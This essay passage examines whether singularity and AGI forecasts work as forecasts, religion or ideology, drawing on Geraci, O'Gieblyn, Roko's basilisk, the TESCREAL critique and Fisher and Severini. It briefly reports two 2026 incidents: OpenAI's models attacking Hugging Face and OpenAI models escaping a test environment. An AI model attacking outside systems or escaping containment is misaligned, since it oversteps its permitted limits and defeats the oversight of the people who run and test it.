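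The most drastic official proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, both on the left, introduced in September 2026. It has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine *Reason* objected that it would criminalise AI that people already use. A law that bans only superintelligence may leave officials unable to act until somebody has built it, while one that bans the steps towards it may cover products already on sale.

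Forecasts of superintelligence obviously influenced a bill with that name, but Sanders had other reasons for it too. In October 2025 his committee staff warned that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years, and he has campaigned for decades against the power of very rich companies. By September 2026 politicians could also point to real incidents, such as that summer's attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, which could justify stricter rules even to someone who thought superintelligence was thirty years away.

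In November Casar said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, would be a priority in the next Congress. It would prohibit what Mowshowitz considers the core of Anthropic's business plan. If the ban passed and superintelligence did not appear in 2028, the forecast would be part of the reason.

### Marketing or conviction?

Marcus calls *AI 2027* "practically marketing materials" for OpenAI and Anthropic, which can raise huge sums if people believe AGI is imminent. The timing of some announcements supports his suspicion. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was warning about AI that could soon improve itself, and urging an industry-wide pause, just as it prepared to sell shares. Anthropic's post also disclosed that Claude now wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, a figure that could serve as both a warning and a sales pitch to investors.

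Anthropic's prospectus is harder to read as an attempt to attract investors with talk of doom. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300, among them "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz, who takes those risks very seriously, complains that Anthropic mentions them only briefly and tries to sound like a normal company. If fear of extinction attracted investors, one would expect more of it in the document that sells the shares. But lawyers write risk factors largely to protect a company from lawsuits, so neither the warning nor its brevity is strong evidence of what the company's leaders believe.

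Legg predicted an early date for human-level AI before he helped found DeepMind, and Amodei was advising Open Philanthropy on AI risk five years before he had a company of his own. Altman's conviction is harder to separate from his ambition, because he was planning OpenAI within months of his public warning in 2015.

The charge of marketing fits Kokotajlo worst of all. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. In the race ending of his scenario, a company much like OpenAI builds the AI that kills nearly everyone. Marcus could rightly reply that a story may help a company whatever its author intended, but "marketing" suggests that helping the company was the purpose.

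Critics also accuse the companies of using the story to obtain rules that suit them. Altman asked the Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license the most powerful models, and a large company can afford a licence more easily than a start-up can. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead. He had moved his public predictions earlier in the meantime, so his company's interests explain the reversal better than his forecast does. The slowdown Anthropic argues for would restrain its competitors too, and according to Mowshowitz the company will not slow down on its own.

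Predictions of early AGI can also come to dominate the industry even if everyone is sincere. Suppose ten out of a hundred researchers expect AGI within five years. Those ten have the most reason to leave their jobs and start companies, and they can offer investors the earliest payoff. If seven of them start companies and only three of the other ninety do, 70% of the founders will have short timelines, compared with 10% of the original hundred researchers.

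## Is the narrative a forecast, a religion or an ideology?

People can sincerely believe in an early singularity for reasons that have little to do with evidence. Some scholars of religion think the belief is an old Christian hope retold with computers. Some critics of the AI industry think it is a political ideology descended from eugenics, the movement to improve humanity by controlling who has children. The political scientists Fisher and Severini treat the belief as a judgement about history that technical skill alone cannot settle.

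### A heaven made of software

Robert Geraci, who studies religion and technology, compared popular books on robotics and AI by Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian texts about the end of the world. *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) finds the same three features in both. Believers feel alienated in the present world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to enter it in purified bodies. Geraci developed the argument in a 2010 book of the same title.

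The table sets his parallels beside I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, which he was not discussing.

| Claimed parallel | Ancient apocalypse | Moravec and Kurzweil | Good's argument of 1965 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coming rupture | God ends a world in which evil rules | Machines overtake human minds | Machines design ever better machines |
| A new world | A new heaven and a new earth | A virtual world of intelligent machines and uploaded minds | Not needed |
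| A new body | The faithful receive purified bodies | People move their minds into machines | Not needed |
| Escape from death | Eternal life | A mind can be copied without limit | Not needed |

The religious parallels fit Moravec and Kurzweil closely. Geraci and Robinson say the two men's claims borrow their structure from texts such as the Book of Revelation. Good's argument shares only the rupture with such texts. The comparison is also a poor fit for people who expect a catastrophe. In *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity*, Geraci describes apocalyptic believers as fundamentally optimistic because they expect a better world to follow this one. He says most films called apocalyptic do not qualify, since they show only the end. By that standard, the ending of *AI 2027* in which AI kills nearly everyone does not qualify either.

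Meghan O'Gieblyn, an essayist who once planned to become a missionary, traces transhumanism to Christian thought in *God in the Machine* (*The Guardian*, 2017). She finds the word "transhuman" in an 1814 translation of Dante, where the poet's body changes as he rises into heaven. In the late nineteenth century Nikolai Fedorov, a Russian Orthodox ascetic, argued that people should use technology to bring about the resurrection themselves. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, proposed in 1949 that a worldwide network of machines would let human minds merge until they reached an "Omega Point" and joined with God. His friend Julian Huxley, a biologist and eugenicist, adopted many of these ideas without God and in 1951 named the result transhumanism.

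O'Gieblyn calls the Omega Point an obvious precursor of Kurzweil's singularity. Fisher and Severini more cautiously describe strong resonances and a "possible" direct link. Two people can also arrive at similar ideas independently, particularly if both grew up among Christians.

Her own experience is better evidence of why the idea appeals. She read *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 2006, a few years after losing her faith, and carried it everywhere like "a secret gospel". She had grown up among pastors who kept announcing new dates for the Rapture, when Christ is supposed to take believers up to heaven. Kurzweil's dates seemed different because he had science behind them. The book could replace her lost religion, but Shane Legg, who read it a few years earlier, took it as a technical argument and came away with a research strategy.

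### What a parallel can prove

The singularity story's resemblance to religion may explain where it got its images and why people want to believe it, but doesn't by itself count against its truth. In *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci adds that no apocalyptic vision has come true so far, which gives people reason to doubt the latest one. He also notes that Kurzweil and Moravec can point to actual technical achievements, which the ancient prophets could not.

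How much the record of failed prophecies matters depends on what one compares the singularity with. No prediction of a transformed world without death has come true. Many predictions that machines would do something only people could do, such as win at chess, have come true, though usually late. Kurzweil makes both kinds of prediction. The record gives good reason to doubt that he will live for ever, but little reason to doubt that software will soon do most office work. Religious language doesn't make a predicted danger less real either, since a preacher could have described nuclear war in the language of Revelation.

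Ozy Brennan, a writer sympathetic to effective altruism, answers the charge of religion differently in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, pointing out that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933. If working together for a better world made a movement a religion, trade unions and hospital charities would be religions too. This is a fair answer to a loose use of the word, but it does not address Geraci's more specific claim about new bodies and escape from death.

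### Roko's basilisk

In 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko posted an argument that critics have cited ever since as proof that the community had a religion. The argument concerns a future superintelligence that wants to help people. The sooner it exists, the more people it can save, so it would want people in 2010 to hurry. It cannot reach back in time, but people in 2010 can guess how it will behave. If they expect it to punish anyone who knew it was possible and did not help to build it, some of them will help. Roko suggested that it might therefore have a reason to carry out such punishments. Anyone who had never heard the argument could not be influenced by it and would be safe, so by this reasoning the post endangered its own readers. The argument became known as Roko's basilisk, after a mythical creature that kills with its stare.

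Many people have compared Roko's argument to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the consequences of wrongly disbelieving are so terrible. It shares the wager's weakness, because a different superintelligence might punish the people who *did* help to build it, and the argument gives no reason to fear one more than the other. It also has a problem that Pascal's wager does not. By the time the machine exists, people have already either helped to build it or not, so punishing them achieves nothing. Roko's argument therefore works only if a rational agent would carry out a threat that others had merely predicted, which decision theorists dispute.

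Yudkowsky thought Roko's basilisk might be dangerous to spread and banned discussion of it for five years. The anthropologist Beth Singler quotes a moderator's notice in *Don't Read This Post* (2016). According to the notice, the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers", and this would justify removing it even if the argument was wrong, "which is hopefully the case". According to the encyclopedia article *Roko's basilisk*, people later dismissed the reports of panic as exaggerated or unimportant.

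The ban made a much better story than the argument did. In 2014 *Slate* called the argument "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". Orbiter's *Sinners in the Hands of an Angry Artificial Intelligence* quotes the *Slate* writer David Auerbach, who explained that for such people the singularity "brings about the machine equivalent of God itself". The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* treats Roko as a "literal" example of religious belief in technology, alongside Way of the Future, a church devoted to AI.

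Singler's own claim is narrower. In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* she studies the episode as "implicit religion", meaning religious patterns among people who do not consider themselves religious. She told a journalist, whose article appears in The Last Word on Nothing's *Redux*, that it was interesting to see an explicitly secular community take up religious categories. The episode supports that observation, but it is poor evidence that the community worshipped or even feared such a machine, since churches that believe in hell usually teach it, whereas LessWrong's moderators deleted the argument. The notice does suggest that at least one of them could not dismiss the argument immediately.

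### Eugenics and the TESCREAL argument

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL in 2023 and published a paper on it in April 2024. It stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (the hope of spreading through space and re-engineering it), rationalism (the movement around LessWrong), effective altruism and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. Torres, a former longtermist, explained in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that the acronym began as shorthand, because so many people in the draft belonged to several of the movements that listing the movements each time had become unmanageable.

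Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises the paper. The main argument has four steps:

1. Early eugenicists, beginning with Francis Galton, tried to improve the "human stock" over generations by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others. Twentieth-century eugenicists also developed transhumanism.
2. Genetic engineering later made it conceivable to improve people within one generation. Modern transhumanists adopted this aim, and the other movements share their history, members and discriminatory attitudes, including a preoccupation with IQ.
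3. People from these movements fund and lead the effort to build AGI, a being of superior intelligence.
4. The effort therefore carries eugenic ideals forward, and talk of utopia and extinction helps companies to avoid responsibility for the harm they do now.

The history in the first step is partly right, since Huxley was a eugenicist. But transhumanism had other ancestors, including the Christians O'Gieblyn describes and socialist scientists such as J. B. S. Haldane. James Hughes, who runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the researcher Eli Sennesh complain that Gebru and Torres ignore the progressive wing of each movement. They repeated this on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025). An idea's ancestry is also weak evidence of its present merits. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the same method against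 the critics, tracing their rhetoric to theological disputes of the early and middle twentieth century.

Besides tracing ancestry, Gebru and Torres quote offensive statements by leading figures and point to approving citations of Charles Murray, a writer they consider a scientific racist. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* discusses raising human intelligence by selecting embryos. This is good evidence about the people concerned, but much weaker evidence about why an engineer works at an AI company. According to Jaiswal, Gebru and Torres accept that many people who work on AGI do not share these views.

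Critics have objected more to the grouping than to the history. *Against TESCREALISM*, by the blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog, argues that anything can be discredited by grouping it arbitrarily with bad things. But this grouping is not arbitrary, because the Extropians' mailing list, the Singularity Institute, LessWrong and the first AI safety donors shared members and money, and Bostrom's institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

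Brennan's better objection is that people who share premises may not share beliefs. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it will cost lives. Both assume that machines can think and that the future will soon become very strange, much as Republicans and Democrats both assume that citizens should elect their leaders. Torres says the two camps want the same future and differ mainly in how likely they think AGI is to kill everyone. That may be true, but people who put the chance at 1% and people who put it at 95% will support opposite laws.

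Some critics argue that the two camps help the industry equally. The science writer Adam Becker, quoted by Religion News Service, says that people who predict destruction by superintelligence serve the same interests as people who predict that it will solve everything. *Whose Safety?* (2026) adds that fear of an apocalypse drives believers to build AGI first rather than stopping them from building it. Altman's 2015 emails fit that description well, but a bill to outlaw superintelligence, such as the one now before Congress, does not. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk, finds that longtermism can lead people either to criticise the race for AGI or to support it.

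Money also explains much of what Gebru and Torres attribute to ideology. According to AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. An investor can want those profits without sharing the ideology. Ideology explains more about the years before 2015, when hardly anyone expected to make money from AGI and most of the few people funding it came from these movements.

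"The TESCREAL Bundle" argues that undefined systems like AGI cannot be properly tested for safety, because standard engineering tests require a specific application, according to the abstract reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society. Testers can sample tasks, as METR does, but they cannot cover every use of a system that its makers say can do anything. The escape of OpenAI models from a test environment in 2026 supports this argument. The argument does not depend on the paper's historical claims, so a transhumanist could accept it as easily as anyone else.

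### Transformationalists and sceptics

Fisher and Severini ask why people expect AGI to transform society, and leave aside whether AGI would be good or bad. They doubt that technical knowledge explains the disagreement about AGI. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited AI researchers, has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and his own fears to being "mildly depressed". Fisher and Severini group people in the debate by what they expect and how certain they are.

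| | Strong form | Weak form |
|---|---|---|
| Transformationalists | AI will inevitably transform society (Vinge, Kurzweil, Altman) | It probably will, if current trends continue and superintelligence is feasible (Bostrom) |
| Sceptics | Machines cannot be intelligent, or nobody can usefully forecast so far ahead (the philosophers John Searle and Margaret Boden, the economist Daron Acemoglu) | Long-range forecasts are possible, but believers use the wrong model (Modis) |

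The classification separates when a person expects the singularity from how confident they are that it will happen, which people often confuse. Individuals do not always fit one category. Fisher and Severini call Vinge a strong transformationalist because he argued that competition would make people build superhuman machines whatever the danger. But in 1998 he ranked no singularity as the second most likely outcome, which is a weak transformationalist's answer.

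In their view, everyone in the table has to answer three questions whose answers cannot be proved scientifically. Is a non-biological intelligence possible, and could people recognise it? How far ahead can one sensibly predict technology? Will innovations come faster than the bottlenecks that hold them up? They conclude that confident transformationalists depend on "a sort of faith in technology". Since they published this in January 2025, some of what they considered unprovable has become easier to test.

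The results of 2026 bear most on the question of machine intelligence. In *AI Narrative Breakdown*, Rehak (2025) wrote that every existing AI system was "undoubtedly" limited to a particular domain and that language models produce variations on a statistical average of the texts they learned from. An AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem is hard to describe as such a variation, because no earlier text contained one. But Rehak's definition of AGI also includes consciousness and emotions, and Searle denied that a program could understand anything, however well it performed. A proof does not answer either of them, so whether machines understand what they are doing remains a philosophical question, even though what they can do is now largely an empirical one.

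Acemoglu's doubts have held up better than one might expect. He argued that without good information about the desired outcome, an AI has to learn from what people do and so will not outperform them. Mathematics provides that information, because a computer can check a proof. Success there is weak evidence of how AI will perform in management or design, where people may disagree for years about whether a decision was right. His claim can be tested, but only in those fields.

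The year has helped us judge only short-term forecasts. *AI 2027* could be compared with events after 12 months and again after 16. Nobody can yet do the same for predictions about 2045, let alone for Kurzweil's curve from the Big Bang to an intelligent universe. Acemoglu limited his economic forecast to ten years, which seems wise.

Progress feeds on itself and leads to a singularity if innovations outpace bottlenecks, and stagnates if they fall behind. Researchers can now partly measure this race. METR estimates that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. If a speed-up of that size spread to all research and then stopped growing, it would offset about 12 years of the estimated decline in research productivity, which halves about every 13 years. A singularity requires the speed-up to keep growing, and one estimate for one company's models cannot show whether it will.

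Fisher and Severini also overstate what believers must argue. They say that anyone who thinks AGI is near must argue that technology will keep progressing exponentially and that history follows a stable long-term pattern. Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity in 2045 depends on both assumptions, but someone who expects AGI in 2029 only has to assume three more years of progress like the last three.

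### What believers do when a date passes

We would expect people to behave differently when a predicted date passes or moves, depending on whether the narrative is a forecast, a religion or an ideology. The history of the singularity offers cases to compare.

| If the belief works mainly as | Believers should | A case that fits | A case that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| A religion | Keep the promise and set a new date, or say that it came true in another sense | Kurzweil's date for outrunning ageing, which moved from about 2011 to 2029 and then 2032 | Kokotajlo's median, which moved earlier again in April 2026 |
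| An ideology that serves its holders | Go on building, and choose dates and policies that suit their interests | Altman, who predicted earlier dates while turning against the licences he had once asked for | Kokotajlo, who risked most of his family's wealth to stay free to criticise OpenAI |
| A forecast based on a judgement about history | Move the date in either direction as evidence arrives, and say why | Kokotajlo's median, which went from 2028 to late 2030 and back to mid-2029 | Kurzweil's 2029, unchanged since 1999 |

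Kurzweil appears twice because he treats his dates differently. His date for outrunning ageing has always stayed within his own possible lifetime, as Geraci would expect. His date for human-level AI has stayed at 2029 for 27 years. It would be very unusual for a forecaster to learn nothing relevant in that time, so this looks more like attachment to the date than forecasting, although many forecasters have since moved their own dates towards 2029.

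Leopold Aschenbrenner is harder to classify because his behaviour fits all three accounts. He still forecast superintelligence in 2028 after his fund's heavy losses. A believer would have kept an early date, and so would a fund manager who needed his clients to stay. An honest forecaster would have kept it too, because losses caused by borrowing are not evidence about AI.

Yudkowsky's change of mind about whether a superintelligence would be good does not fit neatly with calling the narrative a forecast, a religion or an ideology. He changed his mind before his target year of 2005, so a missed date cannot explain it. Self-interest cannot explain it either, because the change meant abandoning much of his published plan.

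Kurzweil's bet with Kapor will provide a clearer case at the end of 2029. If Kurzweil loses and still calls his vision "essentially correct", as he has said he would, he will be a very good example for Geraci's argument that the narrative is religious. If he instead explains which assumptions failed and gives a new date with a probability, he will have behaved like a forecaster.
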